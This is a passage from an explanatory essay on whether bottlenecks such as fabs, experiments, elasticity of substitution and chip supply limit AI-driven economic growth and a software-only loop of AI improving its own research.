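Adding volunteers can shorten a trial only if the effects being measured appear quickly. A vaccine trial that began in July could not show by December how long protection would last, even with a million volunteers. Researchers learned during 2021 that protection weakened, when vaccinated people began to catch the virus more often after about six months.

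## Calculating the overall speed-up

An instant vaccine design would have saved Moderna almost no time. Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors help only with the parts of a program that can run side by side. If a task takes up a share p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes this many times faster:

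1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s gets, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

Suppose a company needs 18 months to design a chip, 36 months to build a fab for it, and 6 months to make and test the first samples. If these steps follow one another, the project takes 60 months. An AI that designs ten times as fast cuts the first step to 1.8 months and the total to 43.8, a speed-up of 1.37. If an existing fab has room for the chip, the project takes 24 months without the AI and 7.8 months with it, a speed-up of 3.1.

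| | With a new fab | With room in an existing fab |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60 months | 24 months |
| Design ten times faster | 43.8 months (1.37 times as fast) | 7.8 months (3.1 times) |
| Design takes no time | 42 months (1.43 times) | 6 months (4 times) |
| Design ten times faster, and a fab built in 20 months | 27.8 months (2.2 times) | 7.8 months (3.1 times) |

The 20 months in the last row is Exyte's figure for a very large fab in Taiwan. Building at that pace speeds up the first project far more than perfecting the AI designer would. The right column applies to a company that has already reserved space at TSMC, and the left column to the world's total output of advanced chips, because the fabs that make them are full.

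Even the left column may overstate the speed-up. Fabs make many different chips, so a chipmaker would normally start building a fab before any one design is finished. If design and construction begin on the same day, the project takes 42 months. The design is ready long before the fab, so designing it faster would not shorten the project.

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is a real example. Its design took nine months instead of the usual 18 to 24, and OpenAI planned to start using the chip about 13 months after tape-out. The whole project would then take about 22 months instead of 31 to 37. Designing the chip two to 2.7 times as fast would make the project 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast overall. AI accounts for only part of the speed-up, and the project used a fab that already existed.

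### When thought can replace equipment

Amdahl's law treats the list of tasks as fixed, but a chipmaker can use extra thought to get by with less equipment, for example by reducing the defects on its wafers. Economists measure this kind of replacement with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how much buyers switch between two inputs when their relative prices change. At an elasticity of 0.5, if the price of thinking halves relative to that of equipment, companies use about 41 percent more thinking per machine. At an elasticity of 0, they need the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, whatever the prices.

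Let T be the amount of thinking and P the amount of physical inputs, each equal to 1 at the start. With weights a and b that add up to 1, and an elasticity of σ,

output = (a × T^ρ + b × P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weights are roughly each input's share of spending at the start. If the elasticity σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1/(a/T + b/P). With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in thinking alone gives 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or 1.98 times the original output, and the ceiling is 2 however much thinking increases. If the physical weight is 0.1, the ceiling is 10. If σ is 1, the formula becomes T^a × P^b. With equal weights, the same hundredfold increase gives ten times the original output, and there is no ceiling.

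| Elasticity | 100 times the thinking, physical weight 0.5 | Ceiling | 100 times the thinking, physical weight 0.1 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 8 | 39 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10 | None | 63 | None |

The row for 0.5 is Amdahl's law again, with spending shares in place of time shares.

The answer depends heavily on the elasticity, which is uncertain. Benjamin Jones cites an earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, covering hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which implies an elasticity of about 0.5 in the median field. But that study looked at how well team members substitute for one another, and thinking may be a worse substitute for equipment such as a furnace than one chemist is for another. Estimates for AI laboratories are even more disputed.

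Jones also suggests a rough test, asking whether progress accelerated sharply when some important research task became vastly faster. A computer can do in a minute a matrix calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced in proportion. This is decent evidence that tasks within research are complements, though it doesn't show how many of the remaining tasks AI will take over.

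The elasticity also depends on how long people have to adapt. A builder whose electrical transformer fails to arrive this week can do very little, but one who hears about the shortage three years ahead can redesign the site to use a different type. If AI finds such alternatives faster than people do, it raises the elasticity, and estimates from past data will be too low.

### Why the O-ring model is optimistic

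Sceptics often illustrate bottlenecks with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because of a faulty rubber seal called an O-ring. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after the O-ring. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025) explains that output in such models is the product of many inputs, so it falls to zero if any one is missing. The physicist William Shockley used the same idea in 1957 to explain why some researchers produce so much more than others.

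When Patel raised the O-ring model as an objection to rapid growth, Besiroglu replied that it is "pretty optimistic". The model multiplies inputs, which assumes an elasticity of 1. If output equals thinking times equipment, a hundredfold increase in thinking raises output a hundredfold with the same equipment. More equipment would also raise output, but a shortage of it doesn't limit how far more thinking can raise output.

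Besiroglu is right about inputs that can grow without limit. In Kremer's version, though, the factors being multiplied are more like the chances that each step goes right, which can't exceed 100 percent. If a rocket launch has ten critical steps that each work 95 percent of the time, the launch succeeds 60 percent of the time. Perfecting one step raises that to 63 percent, and perfecting nine raises it to 95. The model therefore supports much more optimism about an AI that produces more of something than about one that makes a few steps more reliable.

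Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in a chapter also called *AI in Science*, treat scientific productivity as the product of four stages: generating questions, ideas and designs, and then testing them. Under this model, a tenfold gain in any one stage would make science ten times as productive, even if testing stayed slow. That is hard to reconcile with the 41 percent of scientists who say their backlog of untested hypotheses has grown. Testing probably limits science more than this model implies. Agrawal and his co-authors also warn that experiments and clinical trials may keep overall gains small for a long time.

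### Where the freed people and money go

A calculation that assumes some tasks are automated and everything else stays the same misses part of the gain, because people who lose automated jobs can move to the ones that remain. Erdil told Patel that if AI learns remote work before physical work, software engineers might become physical workers, at much higher wages than such workers earn today.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) shows that moving people and equipment from automated tasks to the remaining ones can greatly increase the speed-up. Suppose AI does so much of 90 percent of all tasks that they no longer limit output, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If the people and equipment stay where they are, output rises tenfold. If they all move to the remaining tenth of tasks, each of those tasks gets ten times the resources and output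 rises 100-fold. Even at an elasticity of zero, where the slowest task alone determines output, moving them all would raise output tenfold.

Benjamin Jones makes the same allowance for research, since a laboratory can shift its budget towards whatever AI can't do. His main example assumes an elasticity of 0.5 and that a third of research spending goes on things other than people, including microscopes, buildings, materials and computers.

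| What becomes infinitely productive | Largest possible speed-up of research, per dollar |
|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 1.44 |
| Everything machines do now | 2.25 |
| Everything machines do now, plus a quarter of researchers' tasks | 4 |
| Everything machines do now, plus 90 percent of researchers' tasks | 225 |

For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over at least about half of the researchers' tasks, however capable it was. If it took over 60 percent, machines would need to become about 100 times as productive, and at 80 percent only about ten times. The share of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does each one, so it is important whether abilities spread from one skill to another or developers must train each separately. Jones's figures are for the immediate effect, and he expects later gains to be smaller in many fields because good ideas get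 harder to find.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) get much lower numbers from a similar calculation in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at mental work that now earns a third of national income. If the inputs to all other tasks stay fixed, output rises by 50 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by just under 20 percent at 0.3, the value they prefer. If the freed resources could move to other tasks without friction, the gains would be 125 percent and about 80 percent.

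Which set of figures is more realistic depends on whether the remaining tasks are limited by workers or by equipment. Office workers can learn to install clean-room pipes, and higher wages will attract people to do it. But workers can't substitute for EUV machines, and extra money mostly raises the price of these machines until ASML and its suppliers expand. The smaller figures are probably a better guide to the chip industry over the next few years, and the larger ones to an economy with a decade or more to adjust.

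Erdil and Besiroglu mention other weaknesses in their 100-fold figure. AI won't be infinitely productive, and if it contributed only nine times as much work on each task as people already do, output could rise at most tenfold, even with everything automated. They also estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the human workforce. Nobody has a good estimate of what share of tasks will be hard to automate.

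### Models of the whole economy

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which first appeared in 2017. They built on the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. When machines made food cheaper, for example, people spent much of the savings on services such as medical care rather than on more food. Productivity rises slowly in those services, so average productivity growth came to depend more on the slow industries. In this model, growth can stay modest even when automation is almost complete, and it becomes explosive only under certain conditions, such as full automation of the production of both goods and ideas.

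Benjamin Jones describes a resulting "double bottleneck," in which slow tasks hold back progress within each field and slow fields hold back the economy.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo asks instead what happens in the long run if AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. In Bara's restatement of the formal definition, a task is bottleneck work if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task also grows without limit, or when the value of an extra unit of it rises without limit. Generating electricity would presumably qualify, but live theatre might not, because the rest of the economy could keep growing with the same number of performances.

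In Restrepo's model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Growth then follows the expansion of computing power. This result assumes that AI can do everything, and the model doesn't predict when it will happen. Bara drops that assumption for some physical tasks, but growth continues because the model multiplies mental and physical work together. With equal weights and computing power growing by 22 percent a year, output would grow by about 10 percent a year even if physical work never increased. If the elasticity of substitution between mental and physical work were below 1, output would level off.

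Jones and Tonetti do give dates. They first studied American private business since 1950, asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, a method they call "heroic". They estimate that 87 percent of productivity growth after 1950 would not have happened if firms had kept improving their machines but had automated no more tasks. The estimate falls to 57 percent if the elasticity is 0.1 instead of 0.3, but it still suggests that spreading machines to new tasks was more important than improving them at old ones.

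They then simulated two futures:

- In the first, machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant.
- In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people, which means that the model stops being usable some time before then.

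These figures come from a preliminary draft from March 2026. By July, the faster scenario had growth of 13 percent in 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones is "willing to imagine". The criticism has some force, because both scenarios base their pace on decades of past automation and neither uses measurements of AI's own progress, such as METR's time horizons.

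In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links, the tasks that limit output when everything else improves. He treats Jones and Tonetti's paper as a good example of the economists' side. Part of the dispute is over the elasticity of substitution. Erdil and Besiroglu consider values from 0.45 to 0.87 plausible, based on research into how well machines replace labour in the American economy. They think only values below about a third would prevent massive gains, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

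Research on machines and labour may not be the right guide to how easily tasks can substitute for one another. Jones and Tonetti note that when wages rise, firms also automate more tasks, so the elasticity between machines and workers differs from the elasticity between tasks. That research probably makes tasks look easier to substitute than they are. But even with an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, output rises 27-fold if a tenth of tasks remain unautomated and resources can move freely. If a quarter remain and the elasticity is a third, output rises eightfold, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that numbers like these could prevent explosive growth.

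Other models add to this framework and reach different conclusions. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In the paper's own model, when AI helps every firm to invent, a new product earns money for less time before a rival replaces it. Beyond a certain level of automation, firms may therefore choose smaller and safer improvements.

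### Ceilings and growth rates

Erdil told Patel that economists often answer a claim about growth with a point about the level of output. They ask how much better a haircut or a restaurant meal could get. Output may well have a limit, but that limit doesn't stop growth until the economy reaches it.

The strength of this reply depends on how high the ceiling on output is. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as 30 percent a year. If AI could at most double output, growth at that rate could last only about two years and eight months. A ceiling of ten times today's output would allow nearly nine years of it, and a ceiling of 100 times about seventeen and a half. But the economy might also approach a high ceiling slowly. A hundredfold increase over 80 years, for example, is just under 6 percent a year.

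A sceptic who names a particular bottleneck can do the same calculation. Erdil's example was health care, which accounts for nearly a fifth of American spending. Suppose AI did nothing for health care and removed every limit on the rest of the economy. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise fivefold if workers stayed in their current sectors, and up to 25-fold if they could move into health care. To predict slow growth, the sceptic would have to add more bottlenecks, argue for a lower elasticity, or show that the change would take many decades.

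The order in which AI automates tasks also affects the timing. With an elasticity of 0.5 and resources that can move, automating the first tenth of all tasks raises output by 23 percent. Automating another tenth when only 20 percent of tasks remain quadruples it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) concludes that the large gains will be slow to arrive, because AI must first deal with the vast majority of the weak links. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude from the same pattern that even a steady pace of automation would end in a burst of extremely fast growth. They agree with Jones about the mathematics but expect the last tasks to be automated sooner. They think 30 or 40 years is about the longest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation.

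### Comparing the models with 2026

Software allows the most direct comparison. In the study of 100,000 developers, AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases. Amdahl's law predicts this result if developers had been spending about 26 percent of their time writing code. Other studies put the share between 9 and 61 percent, so 26 percent is plausible. The match is only suggestive, since both measures are crude.

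Measured gains in physical production are much smaller. C.C. Wei credited AI with improving productivity in TSMC's fabs by 1 or 2 percent. Noah Smith described economy-wide productivity growth in mid-2026 as decent but unremarkable.

Unremarkable growth is what we should expect from Jones and Tonetti's calculations. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so at an elasticity of 0.5, even infinite productivity at everything software now does would raise output only once, by about 2 percent. Unremarkable growth counts against the timing of their faster scenario, which starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year. But it is weak evidence about the 2030s, because most of the gains in these models come late.

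The best-known low forecast also can't be tested with this data. Agrawal and his co-authors report that the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add at most 0.9 percent to GDP over ten years. That is less than 0.1 percent a year, too little to distinguish from the economy's ordinary fluctuations. Acemoglu left out the possibility that AI would transform science because he thought it unlikely within the decade. In mathematics, this already looks wrong. *AI #196*, a newsletter post, reported that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, although a theorem adds nothing to GDP until somebody finds a use for it.

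Current output may also understate what AI can already do, because companies are still reorganising their work around it. Erdil expects this adjustment to take less time once AI can replace a worker outright. Companies already know how to take on new staff, and even in a difficult job a new employee might need only about six months to become productive.

### Common errors

Optimists and sceptics both make mistakes when they combine these numbers:

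- Averaging the speed-ups. If half of a project's time becomes 100 times faster and the other half stays the same, the average of 100 and 1 is about 50. The project is only 1.98 times as fast.
- Counting tasks without weighing them. AI could automate 95 of the 100 tasks in a chip project and save very little time if building the fab is one of the other five.
- Confusing the length of a project with the number of projects. An AI that designs ten times as fast lets a team design ten chips in the time it used to need for one, even if each chip still waits years for a fab. That is valuable if fabs can make small batches of all ten.
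- Treating today's weights as permanent. When the elasticity is below 1, thinking takes a smaller share of spending as it gets cheaper, so each further increase adds less. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the first doubling of thinking raises output by a third and the tenth by about 0.1 percent.
- Adding up objections as if they were independent. Suppose a sceptic lists five possible bottlenecks and gives each a 20 percent chance of preventing explosive growth. If they were independent, the chance that at least one does so would be 67 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that many such objections depend on the same elasticity, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and the true chance is lower.
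- Assuming that slow growth in GDP means AI has done little. Coey (2025) argues that AI could transform broad sectors of the economy and greatly raise living standards while total growth stagnates. Small changes in growth also add up. Benjamin Jones calculates that productivity growth of 2.6 percent a year would make living standards about 50 times as high after 150 years. At 1.8 percent, they would be about 15 times as high.

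## Whether AI can keep improving itself through software alone

Many of the delays described in the earlier sections come from having to build a physical object. AI research mostly produces software, and a better program can run in the same data centre as the old one.

This makes AI research the hardest case for the sceptics. Even if they are right about factories and clinical trials, AI might first go through a software-only loop, improving itself many times over through better algorithms, code and data on existing computers. It could then return to the physical problems with much better ideas than today's systems have. Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it is digital, has many clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies know best.

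### How the loop works

1. A developer runs many copies of a model that can do AI research.
2. The copies suggest changes to how the company trains or runs its models, write the code and test it.
3. The changes that work go into the next model, which is cheaper to run, more capable, or both.
4. The same chips can now run more copies, or better ones, and these look for the next improvement.

The AI workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. The chips could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten, while leading companies employ thousands. The calculation assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as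 today's models, and that OpenAI uses none of its chips to serve customers.

Earlier tools also helped people build better ones, but people still did most of the research, and their number grew slowly. If AI does all the research, the number of researchers grows as the software improves. Progress then depends on whether that number grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

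### When the loop accelerates

Let A be the quality of AI software, for example how much work a company gets from a fixed set of chips, and let E be research effort. Economists often assume that

growth rate of A = c × E^λ / A^β

where c is a constant. The exponent λ shows how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β shows how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

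After full automation, software that is twice as good provides twice as much research effort on the same chips, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. This r is the returns to research effort, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort.

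| r | Example | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Fifth doubling, if the first takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | λ = 1, β = 2 | Twice as long | 6 years |
| 1 | λ = 1, β = 1 | The same | 4.5 months |
| 2 | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | 71 percent | About 5 weeks |

Even if r is below 1, a company that suddenly gained millions of automated researchers would still advance quickly at first, but each further doubling would take longer than the last.

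### Estimates of r

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 percent intervals are wide, at 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, but 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

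Chan and colleagues calculated what these estimates would mean after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of training efficiency would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. Better software currently doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. At that starting pace, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

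This result holds only if r stays the same and nothing else limits progress. Extending the calculation by another two months gives infinite software quality, so the formula must fail at some point. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes. Some ideas depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time.

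The data behind r are also poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, but ideas move between fields. The transformer, for instance, uses a type of connection between layers that draws heavily on computer vision research. They also estimated r from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Each year, its computing budget grew about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field roughly tripled. With two-thirds of research spending going to compute, those figures give an r just under 1. This method leaves out research done elsewhere that OpenAI learned from, which probably makes the estimate too low.

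The historical figure for r may also be too high for a loop with a fixed number of chips. Computing power grew enormously over the same period, and some of the progress that these methods credit to researchers may have depended on that growth.

### Chips as a hidden physical input

AI research doesn't need its own factories, but its experiments need chips, which are made in factories. If AI multiplies the number of researchers while the number of chips stays the same, the researchers may have to wait for computing time.

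Ho and Whitfill show that if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 1, and compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, extra researchers have only a third of the effect that the simple formula assumes. Every estimate of r would then fall by a factor of three. The estimate for language models would drop from 1.89 to 0.63, so the loop would fade.

To find out how well researchers can replace compute, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have switched heavily to compute. The answer depended on what counts as an input:

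- In the first model, the input is the total amount of research compute. The elasticity is 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.
- In the second, the input is the number of experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest models. These became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper, because the models grew so fast. The elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and large experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

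Under the first model, the loop accelerates whenever r is above 1. Under the second, it can accelerate only if progress would also have accelerated with a constant number of human researchers and no AI help, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and the authors had to assume, based on one news report about OpenAI, that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. A different ratio wouldn't be a problem if it was constant, but if the ratio changed over time, the second result could be badly wrong.

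A company doesn't need large experiments if small ones give reliable answers. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Researchers already predict some results from very small models, and AI might find ways to do this more often. But *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson) reports research which found that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and confirm. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a study consistent with this, in which researchers retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They traced a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, and only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale.

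But researchers may have found so many improvements for large models because they knew larger models were coming. A company with a fixed number of chips would have more reason to look for other kinds of improvements.

Even with a bottleneck, software progress could accelerate a lot. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers an elasticity of about 0.83. Unlimited AI researchers would then speed up software progress at most about 30-fold, so ten years of progress would take four months. A commenter argued that the ratio of researchers to compute has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson agreed that this is evidence against a strong bottleneck in raw compute, but thought the argument was weaker if the scarce input is large experiments.

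An incident at OpenAI suggests that chips are already in short supply there. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on its Astra models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the number of chips running reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59 percent within a week, and about 85 percent of the freed capacity went to other models. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, though some may have been less valuable. A million AI researchers would propose even more experiments, but they might also be better at choosing which ones to run.

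### Training time and data

Large training runs can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software quality doubles about every 16 days once progress is ten times as fast. A three-month run would then finish with methods nearly six doublings out of date.

Developers could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by shortening training runs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster as the software improves. However, if software becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train the same model in half the time or a better model in the same time, but not both.

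Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Reinforcement learning avoids this shortage in mathematics and programming. AI research also suits this approach fairly well, because an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster or produces a better model. In biology, much of the feedback would have to come from slow laboratory experiments.

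### How much AI research AI already does

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own research. Most of those below come from OpenAI and from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

| Measure | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's new code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% | Who decided what to build |
| Code per Anthropic engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times as much | Whether the code is useful |
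| Output that Anthropic researchers said they produced with AI, compared with none, March 2026 | 4 times as much | People may misjudge their own speed |
| Anthropic research and development done with only high-level human supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Whether the other 74% sets the pace |
| AI agents' running time at OpenAI for every day of human work, August 2026 | 3.1 days | How much of that time was productive |

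The fourth row comes from a later Anthropic publication that Chan and colleagues cite, and is probably the most informative because it covers research as well as code. Anthropic divided its model development into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time spent on it. But Tadepalli notes that the company published only the totals, so nobody outside it can tell which tasks remain.

The companies' own accounts suggest that the work still left to people is mostly judgement. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of what agents produce. In the six months to July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

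Some evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving as well. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had followed an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. Its best model in November 2025 gave a better suggestion than the researcher 51 percent of the time, and its best model in April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. The comparison favours the models, because Anthropic deliberately chose the researchers' mistakes and used another copy of Claude as the judge, so the improvement over five months is more meaningful than either score.

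In another test, Anthropic had AI agents work on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not work nearly as well on full-size models, which shows how results from cheap experiments can fail to carry over to larger systems.

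None of these figures measures the speed of AI progress. Anthropic has said that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take gains roughly ten times larger than those it observes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, rejects this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses that making people's work about five times as fast would be enough. It also doubts that the fourfold figure is real, and Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower.

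### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

The r condition describes what happens after full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors ask whether the loop could already sustain itself. They multiply three elasticities, each measuring the percentage rise in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. If the product is above 1, AI progress accelerates even without more people or chips.

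The first elasticity is how much software efficiency responds to research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and his co-authors set this elasticity at 1. The second is how much AI's capabilities respond to software efficiency. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, and put this elasticity at about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the score. The third is how much research effort responds to capabilities, and it is the hardest to measure.

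To keep up the same pace without more people or chips, those seven points would have to triple research effort again, which is roughly 15 percent more effort per point. To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the earlier model did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. If Anthropic's staff have since become four times as productive, the gain is about 9 percent per point. Multiplying the three elasticities then gives about 0.6, so the loop is not yet strong enough to accelerate by itself. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to become about nine times as productive over those 16 points.

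This conclusion is sensitive to the estimates behind it. Cunningham and his co-authors also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, and the loop would already be past it. On the other hand, the fourfold gain is probably too high. Research inputs may also be growing faster now, since OpenAI says the share of its research compute used to run coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. That would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and his co-authors still think the feedback is getting stronger, because each recent generation of models has helped researchers more than earlier ones did.

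Forecasters disagree. In August 2025 METR asked AI experts and people with strong forecasting records whether growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and software gains, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20 percent chance, and the median forecaster 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. Such an AI might not accelerate progress if limited chips or the difficulty of finding new ideas held it back.

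### When AI improves only part of the process

The feedback could also be strong for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues imagine that training a model requires two algorithms, and that AI is good at improving only one. If each uses half of the compute, then by Amdahl's law, improving that one can at most double overall efficiency, unless somebody improves the other too.

During the early gains, a company could easily mistake this growth spurt, as the paper calls it, for the start of an intelligence explosion. The growth spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its limit. If a program already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, better code can make that part at most twice as fast.

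AI's most impressive results in AI research are on problems where a computer can check the answer quickly. Anthropic regularly tests how much a model can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. A computer can time a program in seconds, but finding out whether a new model design works at full size may take an expensive training run. AI will probably help more with the first kind of problem than with the second as long as checking the answer to the first is so much cheaper.

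### More researchers or better ones

The simple formula for r also treats the number of researchers and their ability as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford. He replaces the formula with a model in which AI research consists of many tasks. In this model, AI can become more capable, which lets it do a larger share of the tasks, or more efficient, which lets the same chips get more done on the tasks it can already do.

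Acceleration can sustain itself only if AI becomes both more efficient and more capable. Efficiency gains alone leave progress limited by the tasks AI can't do, while capability gains alone spread a fixed supply of AI labour over more and more tasks. Each type of progress therefore has its own version of r, and the loop can accelerate only if both are above 1.

| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
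|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The simulations only show how uncertain the inputs are, so the 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. A more reliable result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

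The capability estimate may be too optimistic. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizons and assumes that an AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none longer. Each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60 percent of the work people still do, so three doublings would leave about 7 percent. That comes close to assuming the general-ability view. If some short tasks stay hard because they need a different skill, such as deciding which surprising result to pursue, longer horizons will automate less of the work than the estimate implies. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop.

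### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even if the loop of AI improving its own software did accelerate, it might not help engineers much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between the narrow capabilities AI needs to improve its own algorithms and the broad ones it needs for valuable work in the rest of the economy. Because only the narrow ones contribute to this loop, AI could become extremely good at AI research while its ability to diagnose a fault in a factory improved slowly.

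Better software may at first raise both narrow and broad capabilities. Broad capabilities could fall behind later if they depend on data that nobody has collected, because each further gain in software efficiency would then do less for them. The authors think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. That acceleration would probably also speed up other work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and some computational chemistry.

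AI companies could test the many-skills view by holding training compute fixed, improving only their algorithms, and measuring their models on both AI research and engineering work that played no part in training. The two scores should rise together if the general-ability view is right, and the gap between them should grow if the many-skills view is right. The experiments described earlier, in which training on mathematics helped some other skills and harmed others, suggest a mixed result, but they used small models and changed the training data rather than the algorithms.

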